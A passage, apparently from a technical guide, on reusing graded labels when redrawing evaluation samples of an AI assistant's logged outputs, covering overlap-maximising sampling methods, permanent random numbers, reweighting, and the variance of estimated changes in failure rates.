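| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.273 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.200 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.873 |

The whole loss occurs at B. Its own probability has not changed, but C's has risen, so C sometimes overtakes it.

If the first draw used no random numbers, the evaluator can again assign them afterwards. Fay, in *The Sample Overlap Problem for Systematic Sampling*, sets out Ohlsson's formulas. Give each unit a temporary random number z between 0 and 1. If unit k was the one selected, then

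uₖ = 1 − (1 − zₖ)^pₖ

uⱼ = 1 − (1 − zₖ)^pⱼ × (1 − zⱼ), for every other unit j

The factor that contains zₖ makes the other units' ranking values larger than the selected unit's. Suppose the evaluator graded A, and the temporary numbers for A, B and C are 0.40, 0.70 and 0.25. The permanent numbers are then about 0.23, 0.74 and 0.32. Under the old probabilities, the ranking values are 0.51, 4.52 and 1.95, so A has the smallest value, as required. Under the new probabilities, they are 0.64, 4.52 and 1.30, so A stays in the sample.

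In 2001, Ernst extended the formulas to procedures that select several units from a stratum one at a time. His version needs the order of selection, which few people record. When the order is missing, Fay draws one of the possible orders at random, using the probability of each order given the units selected, and then applies Ernst's formulas.

Fay also adapted the method to systematic sampling, which takes units at a fixed interval down a list. His simulation drew two areas from each of 17 strata, first in proportion to their nursing-home population and then in proportion to the number of adults in group homes. The two samples could share at most 25.9 areas on average. They shared an average of 24.8 with Durbin's method, which selects two units one after the other, and 18.4 with systematic sampling, still about three times the 6.2 expected from independent draws.

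Exponential sampling does less well when the strata themselves change. In *Maximizing Overlap of Large Primary Sampling Units in Repeated Sampling*, Rottach and Murphy tested it at the US Census Bureau on 374 strata from two successive designs of the Current Population Survey, where the units were counties or groups of counties. The average expected overlap was 61%, compared with 35% for independent draws and an upper bound of 81%. A much more complicated method by Ernst, which solves an optimisation problem, achieved 60%.

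### The transportation problem

In 1985, Causey, Cox and Ernst found a way to calculate the largest overlap that any procedure can achieve once both designs are fixed. Their method lists every possible old sample s and every possible new sample t, and counts the units c(s, t) that the two have in common. The unknowns are the joint probabilities x(s, t) that the first draw produces s and the second produces t. The task is to

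maximise the sum, over all pairs, of c(s, t) × x(s, t)

subject to three constraints:

- For each old sample s, the x(s, t) add up to the probability of s under the old design.
- For each new sample t, the x(s, t) add up to the probability of t under the new design.
- No x(s, t) is negative.

Mathematicians call this a transportation problem, because the same equations describe the cheapest way to ship goods from factories with fixed output to shops with fixed demand. It is a form of linear programming, so standard software can solve it. The solution for the three standard answers is as follows.

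| | New sample A | New sample B | New sample C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old sample A | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Old sample B | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Old sample C | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |

The evaluator already knows which old sample s was drawn, so only row s is needed. The new sample is t with probability x(s, t) divided by the row's total. If the old sample was A, the new one is A with probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 and C with probability 0.2, as in Keyfitz's procedure.

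The difficulty is the size of the table, which needs a row for every possible sample. The number of ways to choose 1,500 outputs from a million has almost 4,900 digits. Even small problems can need large tables. If a new stratum has N units that all come from different old strata, and the new sample takes one of them, the table can have N × 2^N cells, or about 21 million for 20 units.

The method also needs the probability of every possible old sample. A simple random sample makes this easy, since all samples are equally likely. But if the evaluator drew the old sample with an overlap procedure, these probabilities are usually impractical to work out. Rottach and Murphy treat them as effectively unknown after one use of the method.

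Ernst's comparison of several procedures, based on the five-unit example with a ceiling of 0.88, shows what each kind of information is worth:

| Procedure | What the evaluator must know about the first draw | Size of new sample | Expected overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollock | Each unit's inclusion probability | Varies | 0.880 |
| Transportation problem | The probability of every possible old sample | Fixed | 0.700 |
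| Ernst (1986) | The probabilities within each old stratum | Fixed | 0.610 |
| Exponential sampling | The probabilities within each old stratum, and that the strata were sampled independently | Fixed | 0.607 |
| Independent draws | Nothing | Fixed | 0.216 |

Pollock's procedure needs the least information about the old sample and has the largest overlap. Its drawback is a variable sample size, as with Poisson sampling.

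### Smaller versions for stratified samples

If the strata have not changed, the evaluator can solve a separate transportation problem in each one. This is manageable for strata of 10 or 20 units, but not for a stratum of 100,000 medical outputs.

Ernst and Ikeda reduced the table by using less information about the old sample. For a new sample of one unit, their procedure ranks the units by how likely each would be to stay if the old sample had included it. The only information it then uses about the old sample is which of its units ranks highest. For N units, the table has N × (N + 1) cells, or 420 for 20 units instead of 21 million. The Census Bureau used the procedure in the 1990s to redesign its Survey of Income and Program Participation and kept 76% of the sampled areas. Independent selection would have kept 29%, and the full transportation problem at most 82%.

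Simple random samples allow a much larger reduction, because all samples of the same size are equally likely. *Optimizing the expected overlap of survey samples via the northwest corner rule* (2006) groups the possible samples so that the transportation problem has a simple solution. The sampler first draws the number of units that will enter and leave the sample, then chooses those units at random. In simulations, the procedure compared favourably with a popular method based on permanent random numbers.

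The same reasoning gives the evaluator an easy way to allocate 600 places to medical outputs. Suppose 143 of the 1,500 graded outputs are medical. The evaluator keeps all 143, adds 457 ungraded medical outputs at random, and keeps a random 900 of the 1,357 graded outputs on other subjects. Every set of 143 medical outputs was equally likely to be in the old sample, so the 600 are a simple random sample of all medical outputs. Likewise, the 900 are a simple random sample of all outputs on other subjects. The expected overlap equals the ceiling of 1,050. The method keeps the sample size fixed and requires no stored random numbers or linear programming.

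An evaluator who needs two sets at once, such as one for a general report and one for a medical review, can use a procedure that Ernst published in 1998 and that Tiwari and Chilwal describe in *An optimal controlled selection procedure for sample coordination problem using linear programming*. Each unit has a row of four probabilities: that it is in the first sample only, the second only, both, or neither. For answer A in the earlier example, these are 0.1, 0, 0.4 and 0.5. Random rounding turns one entry in each row into 1 and the others into 0, while keeping both sample sizes fixed. The expected overlap equals the ceiling. Tiwari and Chilwal object that the procedure is tedious and often makes it impossible to estimate the variance of the results. They propose a linear program that avoids the variance problem.

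### When a design can reach the ceiling

Matei and Tillé (2005) worked out exactly when two designs can reach the overlap ceiling. They divide the units into those whose inclusion probability rises or stays the same and those whose probability falls. The designs reach the ceiling if and only if

- a unit whose probability has not fallen never leaves the sample, and
- a unit whose probability has fallen never enters it.

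Suppose a unit's inclusion probability rises from 0.2 in the old sample to 0.3 in the new one. Its chance of being in both samples can be at most 0.2, its chance of being in the old one. It reaches this maximum only if the new sample includes it whenever the old one does. If the probability falls instead, the same argument applies with the two samples swapped. Exponential sampling does not reach the ceiling in the three-answer example because B sometimes leaves the sample even though its probability has not fallen.

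Matei and Tillé turned these conditions into a procedure. It starts with a table of joint probabilities for independent draws and sets the probability of every pair of samples that breaks a condition to zero. It then rescales the rows and columns in turn until their totals match the two designs again. This requires less computing than linear programming, but it fails if an entire row or column is zero, because rescaling can't make its total positive.

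### Controlled selection

Matei and Skinner get around this obstacle with controlled selection, which fixes only each unit's inclusion probability and lets the probabilities of whole samples change. A linear program then minimises the probability of selecting samples that prevent the overlap from reaching its upper bound.

One of their examples has three units in the old frame and four in the new one, with two units in each sample. The inclusion probabilities of units 1, 2 and 4 rise, and that of unit 3 falls. No old sample can lead to the new sample {3, 4}, because every old sample contains at least one of units 1 and 2, and neither may leave.

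The original example gives no probabilities, so the figures here are illustrative. The old samples {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} have probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The new inclusion probabilities of units 1 to 4 are 0.7, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3. Both designs in the table satisfy these inclusion probabilities.

| New sample | Probability, original design | Probability, controlled design |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 0.50 | 0.40 |
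| {1, 3} | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| {2, 3} | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| {1, 4} | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| {2, 4} | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| {3, 4} | 0.10 | 0 |

The overlap can be at most 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.5 units. The original design can reach only 1.4, while the controlled design reaches 1.5. But under the controlled design, units 3 and 4 can't appear together, and the evaluator can't get an unbiased estimate of the variance unless every pair has a positive chance of being observed.

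Matei and Skinner also apply their method to a five-unit example from Causey, Cox and Ernst. The old design has 12 possible samples, including an empty one with probability 0.12, and the new design selects one unit. The transportation problem gives an expected overlap of 0.88, because an empty old sample cannot overlap with the new one. Controlled selection raises the expected overlap to its upper bound of 0.90 by changing the old design, which then has only six possible samples, none of them empty.

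An evaluator who has already graded the old sample cannot get that improvement. Matei and Skinner note that their method works for successive samples only if the conditions do not rule out any of the possible old samples. When that holds, the evaluator can adjust the new design without changing the old one, as in the four-unit illustration. Matei and Skinner also say the practical value of the extra overlap needs more research.

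Matei later tried controlled selection on data for Swiss municipalities in *Maximal, minimal sample co-ordination and associated bounds*, with mixed results. In one case, the old sample was four of 20 municipalities, and the new one was three of the 18 that remained in the stratum. The table had 4,845 rows and 816 columns. The expected overlap could be at most 3 municipalities, but controlled selection reached only 2.204. Matei and Tillé's simpler procedure reached 2.916 after a tiny positive number replaced the zeros in the blocked rows.

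Random selection by hand would have done even better here. The sampler could keep three of the surviving municipalities at random or, if only two had survived, keep both and add one. Only 153 of the 4,845 possible old samples leave two survivors, so the expected overlap is 3 − 153/4,845, or about 2.97. An evaluator with a simple random sample of outputs therefore gains little from the elaborate methods, which are more useful for small strata with unequal probabilities, such as groups of large customers.

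### Filling quotas by hand

Rottach and Murphy's definition of an overlap method requires a probability sample with known selection probabilities. Hand-picking outputs from the old graded set to fill a quota for each kind does not meet this definition, because nobody knows the probability that a person would have picked a particular output. The result can still look much like a coordinated sample, with the same 600 medical outputs and 900 others.

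Suppose the old set has 1,350 graded outputs on non-medical subjects, of which 4% are failures. The 1,080 clear-cut outputs have a failure rate of 2.5%, and the 270 borderline ones have a failure rate of 10%. An evaluator who prefers clear-cut cases, because their labels seem safer to reuse, might fill the 900 places with 810 clear-cut outputs and 90 borderline ones. The expected failure rate in the new set is then 3.25%. A quota for borderline cases would correct this bias, but the evaluator's choices could still favour some other feature that affects the failure rate.

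Keeping every old unit that still fits a quota is also wrong, even though it involves no personal judgment. In the three-answer example, an evaluator who always kept the old answer would get perfect overlap, but the inclusion probabilities would still be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Weighting by the intended probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 would then overcount A by 25% and undercount C by a third. Keyfitz's procedure prevents this by dropping A a fifth of the time.

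A hand-picked set can still serve as a regression test, which checks whether known problems have returned.

### When the first inclusion probabilities are unknown

All the coordinated methods above depend on the first draw's probabilities. If the evaluator uses the wrong ones, the new sample's probabilities will also be wrong, and the evaluator will not be able to detect the error from the weights.

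Suppose the old sample was meant to include every output with probability 0.0015, but the sampling script, unknown to the evaluator, included outputs that users had flagged with probability 0.003. The new design gives every output a probability of 0.001, so the evaluator keeps each graded output with probability 0.001/0.0015, or two thirds. Unflagged outputs then have the intended probability, but flagged outputs have a probability of 0.002, twice what was intended. If 5% of outputs are flagged, 20% of flagged outputs are failures, and the overall failure rate is 4%, the new estimate will be about 4.8%.

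Even if the old design was not uniform, the evaluator can sometimes reconstruct its selection probabilities by rerunning the old sampling script many times on a saved copy of the frame and counting how often it selects each kind of output. Estimating a separate probability for each output would take far too long, since 10,000 runs would select a typical output only about 15 times.

If reconstruction is impossible, the old labels lose nearly all their value for coordination. The evaluator can still treat the 1,500 graded outputs as a separate group, count each of their failures once, and draw a new random sample from the other 998,500. The estimate is unbiased no matter how the old outputs were chosen, because the evaluator has graded the whole group. But the group makes up only 0.15% of the log, so the new sample has to be almost as large as it would be without the old labels.

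## Updating the sample for new outputs, deleted outputs and a changed traffic mix

Once every output has a permanent random number, updating the sample is routine. An update has six steps:

1. Close the new frame and save a copy.
2. Give each birth, an output that has entered the frame since the last draw, its own random number.
3. Remove the deaths, which are outputs that users have deleted or that are now too old for the window.
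4. Calculate every output's inclusion probability from the new frame.
5. Apply the selection rule to the whole frame, without regard to which outputs already have labels.
6. Look up the selected outputs in the archive of labels. Copy the labels that are still valid and send the other outputs to graders.

New outputs get ordinary random numbers between 0 and 1, even if the evaluator had to assign the older outputs' numbers based on the first sample. A new output could not have been selected in the first draw, so that draw doesn't restrict its number. The same applies to records that arrive late.

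Grading can start before the window closes. Royce, in *Issues in Coordinated Sampling at Statistics Canada*, describes how the office sampled tax records while it was still processing the forms and had no complete list. It computed a number from each record's identifier and selected the record if the number was below a fixed limit. The assistant's evaluator could likewise grade a new output on the day it appears if its number is below 0.00075. That output will almost certainly be in the next sample unless the window holds more than two million outputs.

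### When traffic grows or shrinks

Suppose the window moves by 30 days and 666,667 of the old outputs remain in it. Usage has surged, so the new window holds two million outputs, twice as many as before. The sample size is still 1,500, so each output's inclusion probability falls from 0.0015 to 0.00075. About 1,000 graded outputs are still in the window, but half of them have numbers above 0.00075 and leave the sample. The evaluator keeps about 500 labels and has to buy 1,000.

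The table compares this with steady and falling traffic. In each case, 666,667 outputs remain from the old window.

| Outputs in new window | Inclusion probability | Retained units | Fresh units from the old window | Fresh units among births |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800,000 | 0.001875 | 1,000 | 250 | 250 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0015 | 1,000 | 0 | 500 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.00075 | 500 | 0 | 1,000 |

When traffic falls, the inclusion probability rises, and the sample gains 250 older outputs that narrowly missed selection last time. Like new outputs, these need to be graded.

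When traffic grows, the evaluator drops 500 valid labels to keep the sample proportional to the window. If the evaluator kept all 1,000 and graded only 500 births, older outputs would make up two thirds of the sample but one third of the window. If 4% of the older outputs and 6% of the births are failures, the true failure rate is 5.3%, but a plain average of this sample would give 4.7%. Keeping the old inclusion probability of 0.0015 would also retain all 1,000 labels, but the sample would grow to 3,000 and need 2,000 new labels.

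### When the allocation between topics changes

A uniform sample adjusts to a new mix of topics automatically, because a topic that becomes more common has more of the smallest random numbers. An evaluator who fixes the number of outputs sampled from each topic has to recalculate the inclusion probabilities. If the number of medical outputs rises from 100,000 to 200,000 and the evaluator still samples 600 of them, the inclusion probability of each falls from 0.006 to 0.003.

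The evaluator may also want to change the number of sample places for each topic. Suppose three topics, used as strata, had 600, 600 and 300 graded outputs. The topics' sizes have not changed, but the evaluator now wants 450, 600 and 450. If the frame is also unchanged, the overlap ceiling is the sum of the smaller of each topic's old and new numbers, 450 + 600 + 300 = 1,350, and the evaluator buys 150 new labels. If a third of each topic's outputs has been replaced, the ceiling falls to two thirds of 1,350, or 900.

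| Topic | Graded last time | Still in the window | Places now | Retained | Fresh, from the old window | Fresh, births |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 600 | 400 | 450 | 300 | 0 | 150 |
| Second | 600 | 400 | 600 | 400 | 0 | 200 |
| Third | 300 | 200 | 450 | 200 | 100 | 150 |
| Total | 1,500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 900 | 100 | 500 |

On the first topic, 100 graded outputs leave the sample although they are still in the window. The evaluator should keep their labels in the archive. If the topic gets its 600 places back at the next draw, about 50 of these outputs will still be in the window and will return to the sample already graded.

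### Whether births get their fair share

If new outputs make up a third of the frame, they should make up about a third of a uniform sample. Selecting the outputs with the smallest random numbers achieves this, because the numbers for new and older outputs come from the same distribution.

Other rules can fail. *Permanent and Collocated Random Number Sampling and the Coverage of Births*, by Ernst, Valliant and Casady, examines permanent random numbers and collocated ones, which statisticians make by sorting the units by random number and then spacing them evenly. Both methods were in wide use, but few people had studied how they behave when units join a population (births) or leave it (deaths). Each method gives births and persisting units approximately proportional shares in some circumstances, but the two differ substantially in important cases. A later version by Ernst and colleagues concentrates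 on fixed-size samples in which every unit is replaced at each draw.

The starting point of the selection can cause problems. In *Synchronised Sampling*, McKenzie and Gross describe a system that the Australian Bureau of Statistics has used since 1983. The system selects the units whose random numbers lie in an interval. The interval always starts at the number of an existing unit, which puts that unit in the sample. To replace the whole sample, the Bureau starts the next interval where the last one ended.

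Suppose a stratum for a rare language has eight older outputs and two births, and the new interval starts at an older output, which always takes the first place. With two places, the second goes to a birth with probability 2/9, so births fill 0.22 places on average instead of their fair share of 0.40. With only one place, no birth can enter. In a stratum with 500 places, births lose only about 0.2% of their share to the same effect.

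An evaluator who wants as much overlap as possible has no reason to move the interval. Starting the interval at zero every time avoids the problem, even in the smallest strata.

### When units change stratum

Firms grow, move and change industry, so they often belong to a different stratum at the next draw. Kish and Scott extended Keyfitz's idea to this case in 1971, for samples of more than one unit per stratum. Nedyalkova, Pea and Tillé (2008), in *Sampling Procedures for Coordinating Stratified Samples*, set out the procedure:

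1. Draw a new sample from the new strata, independently of the old one.
2. Sort both samples into cells. Units in the same cell share both their old stratum and their new one.
3. Within each cell, replace randomly chosen new units with randomly chosen units from the old sample, until one or the other runs out.

Suppose one cell contains outputs that moved from "general" to "medical", and 12 of them are already graded. If a new independent draw selects 9 outputs from this cell, the evaluator replaces them with 9 of the 12 graded outputs, chosen at random. If it selects 15, the evaluator uses all 12 graded outputs and adds 3 ungraded ones. These substitutions don't bias the sample, because the independent draw determines how many outputs come from each cell, and every output in a cell is equally likely to be included.

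Kish and Scott's method doesn't need the random numbers from the first draw, but it loses overlap when the cells are small. The two samples' counts in a cell vary independently, and the overlap is the smaller count. If each sample averages five units in a cell, the two share only about 3.75 on average, which is a loss of a quarter of the possible overlap. With an average of 500 units, the loss is about 2.5%.

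Nedyalkova and colleagues point out that the method becomes very complicated with more than two samples. Statistics Canada adapted it for a monthly survey of wholesale and retail trade. Royce reports that the procedures could become quite complex and were not well suited to coordination with other surveys.

Later methods rearrange permanent random numbers after each draw. Cotton and Hesse's method, from the French statistical office INSEE, gives the largest numbers to units that have just been selected, so the next survey is less likely to select them again. Rivière's method rearranges numbers only within microstrata, the groups of units that have shared a stratum in every survey so far. Microstrata shrink quickly when the strata are revised. If an evaluator sorts outputs into 20 topics and revises the topics three times, there are up to 20⁴ = 160,000 possible microstrata for 1,500 graded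 outputs.

These rearrangements are easy to get wrong. Nedyalkova and colleagues tested six new variants on a population of 16 units over four draws. Three gave incorrect inclusion probabilities, although their rules looked reasonable and the first two draws were always correct. In a separate test, they applied Rivière's method but left out one earlier survey when forming the microstrata. Every unit should have had an inclusion probability of 0.375 in the fourth draw, but the simulated probabilities ranged from about 0.33 to 0.42.

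An evaluator who wants only positive coordination can avoid this risk by never changing the numbers. Anyone who invents an update rule should simulate at least four rounds on a small frame, because all six variants would have passed a two-round test.

### Treating a mover as a death and a birth

The Australian system treats a unit that changes stratum as a death in the old stratum and a birth in the new one. The unit keeps its random number, but each stratum has its own selection interval, so a number inside the old stratum's interval may be outside the new one's.

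When the office redesigned its Engineering Construction Survey in 1999, the number of strata rose from 129 to 265 and the sample from 2,500 to 3,000. The frame grew from about 15,000 units to about 26,000, and about 9,000 units were in both frames. The two samples shared 501 units, 30% of the possible maximum of 1,628, even though McKenzie and Gross had chosen the new intervals to include as many of the old units as possible.

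Searching for the best interval also introduces a small bias, because it favours units already in the sample. McKenzie and Gross reduce the bias by starting at the unit after the best starting point. If every stratum's interval starts at zero, no search is needed, and a unit that moves to a stratum with the same or a higher inclusion probability normally stays in the sample.

### A new topic classifier

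A new topic classifier can move hundreds of thousands of the assistant's outputs between strata at once. How many existing labels can be reused then depends on how those outputs' random numbers are handled.

Suppose the three topics are the same size and have 600, 600 and 300 places. The window has not moved, but a new classifier reassigns 30% of each topic's outputs to the other two topics, half to each. Each topic's size and number of places stay the same.

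| Random numbers | Expected overlap | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| Every output keeps its number | about 1,410 | about 90 |
| Outputs that change topic get new numbers | about 1,050 | about 450 |
| All outputs get new numbers | about 2 | about 1,498 |

The case in the last row can happen by accident. If the evaluator computes each random number from both the output's identifier and its topic, every number changes when the new classifier uses different topic names. The calculation should therefore use only the identifier.

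When outputs keep their numbers, the only loss comes from changes in inclusion probability. Outputs that move between the first two topics keep the same probability, so they cause no loss. The probability halves or doubles for outputs that move to or from the third topic. The loss is greater if the evaluator samples one topic much more heavily. For example, in the design that gives 600 places to 100,000 medical outputs, each medical output has a probability of 0.006, compared with 0.001 for the rest. If a new classifier moves 20,000 outputs out of the medical group and 20,000 others into it, the evaluator needs about 100 new labels.

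The evaluator can avoid even this loss by drawing the sample with the old classifier and using the new one only to report results. The number of graded outputs in each of the new classifier's topics then depends on chance, and a rare topic may have too few.

Whichever classifier the evaluator uses for sampling has to classify every output in the frame. Graders often notice that an output is recorded under the wrong topic. If the evaluator corrects the record and uses the correction in the next draw, the output's inclusion probability will depend on whether someone has graded it.

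Suppose the classifier wrongly puts 10,000 medical outputs with the rest. About 10 of them are in the sample, each with a weight of 1,000. If graders move these 10 to the medical group, each one's weight falls to 167, and together they represent about 1,670 outputs instead of 10,000. No other misclassified outputs are added to make up the difference, because the classifier still puts them with the rest, where only outputs with a number below 0.001 are sampled. The evaluator can use the graders' corrections in reports but should keep the classifier's topic for sampling and weighting.

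### A precedent from knowledge graphs

The closest precedent for updating a graded data set comes from knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". Their owners estimate accuracy by having people check a sample of facts, and the sample needs updating as the graph grows. In 2019, Gao and colleagues proposed two ways to do this without starting again.

Their reservoir method groups facts by subject and gives each group a key, r^(1/size), where r is a random number between 0 and 1. Larger groups tend to get larger keys. The sample consists of the groups with the largest keys, so a new group replaces the sampled group with the smallest key if its own key is larger. Choosing the largest keys is the same as choosing the smallest values of −log(r)/size, which has the same form as the ranking value in Ohlsson's exponential sampling. The reservoir is therefore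 a form of sampling with permanent random numbers.

Their stratified method keeps every old label. It treats each batch of new facts as a separate stratum, samples only from that batch, and combines the results, weighting each stratum by its size.

Gao and colleagues compared the reservoir and stratified methods on a graph of facts about films, using simulated correctness labels. Both took less labelling effort than drawing a new sample, and the stratified method took 20% to 67% less than the reservoir method. But when the first sample happened to overstate the graph's accuracy, the stratified method's error persisted through most of 30 updates, whereas the reservoir method corrected it after five to ten. This would matter less for the assistant, because its labels leave the 90-day window after three draws.

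When traffic grows, the stratified method can give a more precise estimate than the coordinated sample for the same grading cost, though its weights are unequal. In the example with two million outputs, the evaluator could keep all 1,000 surviving labels as one stratum and grade 1,000 new outputs as another, with weights of one third and two thirds. If both groups have similar failure rates, the estimate is about as precise as one from a simple random sample of 1,800. The coordinated sample also needs 1,000 new labels but has only 1,500 outputs in total.

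Later work has mostly improved single evaluations. In *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Knowledge Graph Accuracy*, Marchesin and Silvello (2024) showed that the standard confidence intervals in Gao and colleagues' method are unreliable when accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. In one example, the graph's true accuracy was 90%, but all 30 sampled facts were correct, so the standard interval had zero width at 100%. The Wilson interval, which they recommend, ran from about 89% to 100%. An evaluator who grades a small batch of new outputs and finds no failures would also get a zero-width standard interval.

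Martinelli, Marchesin and Silvello (2026), in *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality*, applied the sampling design to 11,184 links between terms in medical abstracts and entries in standard vocabularies. Experts checked 2,749 of the links, which gave an estimated accuracy of 91.5%, plus or minus 4.7 percentage points. The design took about 29% less expert time than a simple random sample of the same size.

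In *LLMs as Stratification Signal*, Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello formed strata from language models' predictions about which facts are correct, and cut annotation costs by 11% to 54%. An evaluator using this approach would have to restratify whenever the predicting model changed, just as with a new topic classifier.

*Cost-Effective Quality Evaluation for Evolving Knowledge Graphs* (Marchesin, Silvello and Alonso, 2026) describes updating as an open problem for knowledge graphs. A verified fact can later become false, for example when an athlete changes teams, so the graph's owner has to decide which facts to recheck on a limited budget. Logged outputs are easier in this respect if the rubric judges each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it.

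## Estimating failure rates and changes from a partly reused set

Once graders have finished the fresh outputs, every output in the set has a label, either new or reused. The evaluator weights each output based on its inclusion probability in the new draw, regardless of which kind of label it has.

### Weighting retained and fresh units

The weight of output i is 1/qᵢ, where qᵢ is its new inclusion probability. This also applies to retained outputs, so qᵢ replaces the old probability, pᵢ, and is used instead of the chance that the output stayed in the sample after being in it once. Henry, Testa and Valliant (2008), in *Variance Estimation for Estimators of Between-Year Change in Totals*, distinguish these probabilities for the US tax authority's samples of tax returns, which use permanent random numbers. If a sampled return moves to a stratum with a higher sampling rate, it is certain to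 stay, so its conditional probability is 1. Its weight uses its unconditional probability, which is the new stratum's rate.

In the assistant's change of design, 600 of the 1,500 places go to medical outputs and the window stays the same. Suppose 20% of medical outputs and 8% of the others fail.

| Group | Graded outputs | Failures | Correct weight | Old weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, retained | 150 | 30 | 167 | 667 |
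| Medical, fresh | 450 | 90 | 167 | none |
| Other subjects, retained | 900 | 72 | 1,000 | 667 |

With the correct weights, the estimate is 92,000 failures in a million outputs, or 9.2%. An evaluator who left the old weights on the retained outputs would get 83,000 failures, or 8.3%. Dividing the 83,000 by the sum of these mixed weights instead of by a million would give 10.7%.

If the sample size is random, as in Poisson sampling, the evaluator should again divide by the sum of the weights:

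estimated failure rate = (sum of yᵢ / qᵢ) ÷ (sum of 1 / qᵢ)

According to Ohlsson's formulas, this ratio lowers the variance of an estimated total by about Y²/n, where Y is the true total and n is the intended sample size. The reduction is therefore small when the evaluator is counting something rare. With a 10% failure rate and an intended sample of 1,500 outputs, the standard error of the failure rate falls only from 0.82 to 0.77 percentage points.

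The tax authority applies the same correction within each stratum, dividing the number of returns in the stratum by the number actually sampled. If the assistant's sample contained 580 of the 100,000 medical outputs instead of 600, each would get a weight of 172 instead of 167. Given the number drawn from each topic, the outputs are a simple random sample of that topic, so the standard variance formulas apply. The method fails if a topic has no graded outputs, so the evaluator should merge very small topics before the draw.

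An evaluator can also correct for the mix of new and older outputs in the sample. If births make up a third of the window but 530 of the 1,500 sampled outputs, the evaluator can reduce their weights so that they sum to a third of the total. The evaluator must group outputs by when they entered the log, not by whether their labels are copies. When traffic falls, for example, the sample gains some older outputs that have never been graded, and these belong in the same group as the retained ones.

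### In what sense the new set is representative

Over many repetitions of both the first draw and the update, each output enters the new sample with probability qᵢ. The weighted estimate is therefore right on average, and its 95% confidence interval contains the true rate about 95% of the time. In this unconditional sense, the new set is as representative as one drawn from scratch.

The guarantee no longer holds given a particular first sample. Suppose the true failure rate is a steady 10%, but the first sample contained 165 failures (11%) by chance. After the window moves by 30 days, the 1,000 retained outputs include about 110 failures and the 500 fresh ones add about 50, so the second estimate is 10.7% on average. An independent draw would average 10% regardless of the first result.

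As old outputs leave the window, the inherited error falls to about 0.3 points at the third draw and disappears at the fourth. If the reference period were frozen and the design unchanged, the error would never disappear, because the evaluator would keep the same 1,500 outputs.

Successive confidence intervals also tend to miss the true rate together. When two sets share two thirds of their outputs, the errors of their estimates have a correlation of about 0.67. If the first interval misses the true rate, the second misses it about 30% of the time, compared with 5% for an independent sample. Two consecutive estimates of about 11% are therefore weaker confirmation of that rate than two estimates from independent samples would be.

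The evaluator can correct for chance imbalances in traits that the sampling frame records. If the first sample contained too many coding questions, weighting each topic to its known size removes the excess from the second estimate as well as the first. This weighting can't correct for sampled coding answers that happened to be worse than the rest, because the frame doesn't record answer quality.

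### The variance of a change and of an average

Suppose each round has 1,500 outputs, the two rounds share 1,000, and 10% of outputs fail. Let C be the number of failures among the shared outputs, D the number among the 500 that left the sample, and F the number among the 500 fresh ones. Then

old rate = (C + D) / 1,500

new rate = (C + F) / 1,500

change = (F − D) / 1,500

average of the two rates = (2C + D + F) / 3,000

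The shared outputs cancel out of the change because their labels are the same in both rounds. In the average, they count twice.

The grade of one output has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The variances of independent grades add up, so C has a variance of 90, while D and F have 45 each. It follows that

variance of the change = (45 + 45) / 1,500² = 0.00004

variance of the average = (4 × 90 + 45 + 45) / 3,000² = 0.00005

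The standard errors are the square roots, 0.63 percentage points for the change and 0.71 for the average. With two independent samples, the number of failures in each round would have a variance of 135, and the standard errors would be 1.10 points for the change and 0.55 for the average.

| Shared outputs | New labels in second round | Standard error of change (points) | Standard error of average (points) |
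|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500 | 1.10 | 0.55 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 1,500 | 0 | 0 | 0.77 |

Reusing outputs makes the average over both rounds less precise because the rounds contain fewer distinct outputs. If two rounds of 1,500 outputs share 1,000, they contain 2,000 distinct outputs instead of 3,000. If they share all 1,500, the second round adds no information about the failure rate.

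These figures depend on several assumptions:

- Outputs that leave, stay and enter all fail at the same 10% rate, and one output's failure tells nothing about another's. If the evaluator samples several outputs per user, the standard errors are larger.
- Both samples are simple random samples with equal weights, and they are small compared with the log.
- The number of shared outputs is fixed at 1,000. In practice it varies a little from draw to draw.
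- The evaluator copies every shared label, and graders apply the same standard to the fresh outputs as they did to the old ones.

In a survey that asks again, a unit's two answers usually differ. Kolenikov and Angeles (2005), in *On reuse of clusters in repeated studies*, derive the general formula for the change, and the same steps give one for the average:

variance of the change = 2 × (1 − rρ) × S² / n

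variance of the average = (1 + rρ) × S² / (2n)

Here r is the proportion of the sample shared between rounds, S² is the variance of a single unit's value, and ρ is the correlation between a unit's two values. When labels are copied, ρ = 1. If graders regraded the 1,000 shared outputs and the two sets of grades had a correlation of 0.6, the standard error of the change would be 0.85 points.

An evaluator who ignores the overlap will report the wrong uncertainty for both the change and the average. In *Variance estimation of changes in repeated surveys*, Qualité and Tillé studied the Swiss survey of value added, which selected 11,210 companies in 1999 and surveyed them again in 2000 and 2001. They found that treating the years as independent greatly overstates the variance of the change. In the assistant's case, the evaluator would report an error of 1.10 points for the change instead of 0.63,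 which could hide a real deterioration. The reported error for the average would be 0.55 points instead of 0.71.

### What copied labels do to a measured change

Henry and colleagues split a change in a total into births, deaths and units present in both years. For copied labels, a similar split gives

change in the estimated number of failures = (sum of yᵢ / qᵢ over outputs that entered the sample) − (sum of yᵢ / pᵢ over outputs that left it) + (sum of yᵢ × (1/qᵢ − 1/pᵢ) over shared outputs)

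Shared outputs appear only in the last term, which is zero if their weights stay the same. The measured change therefore comes entirely from outputs that were added, dropped or reweighted.

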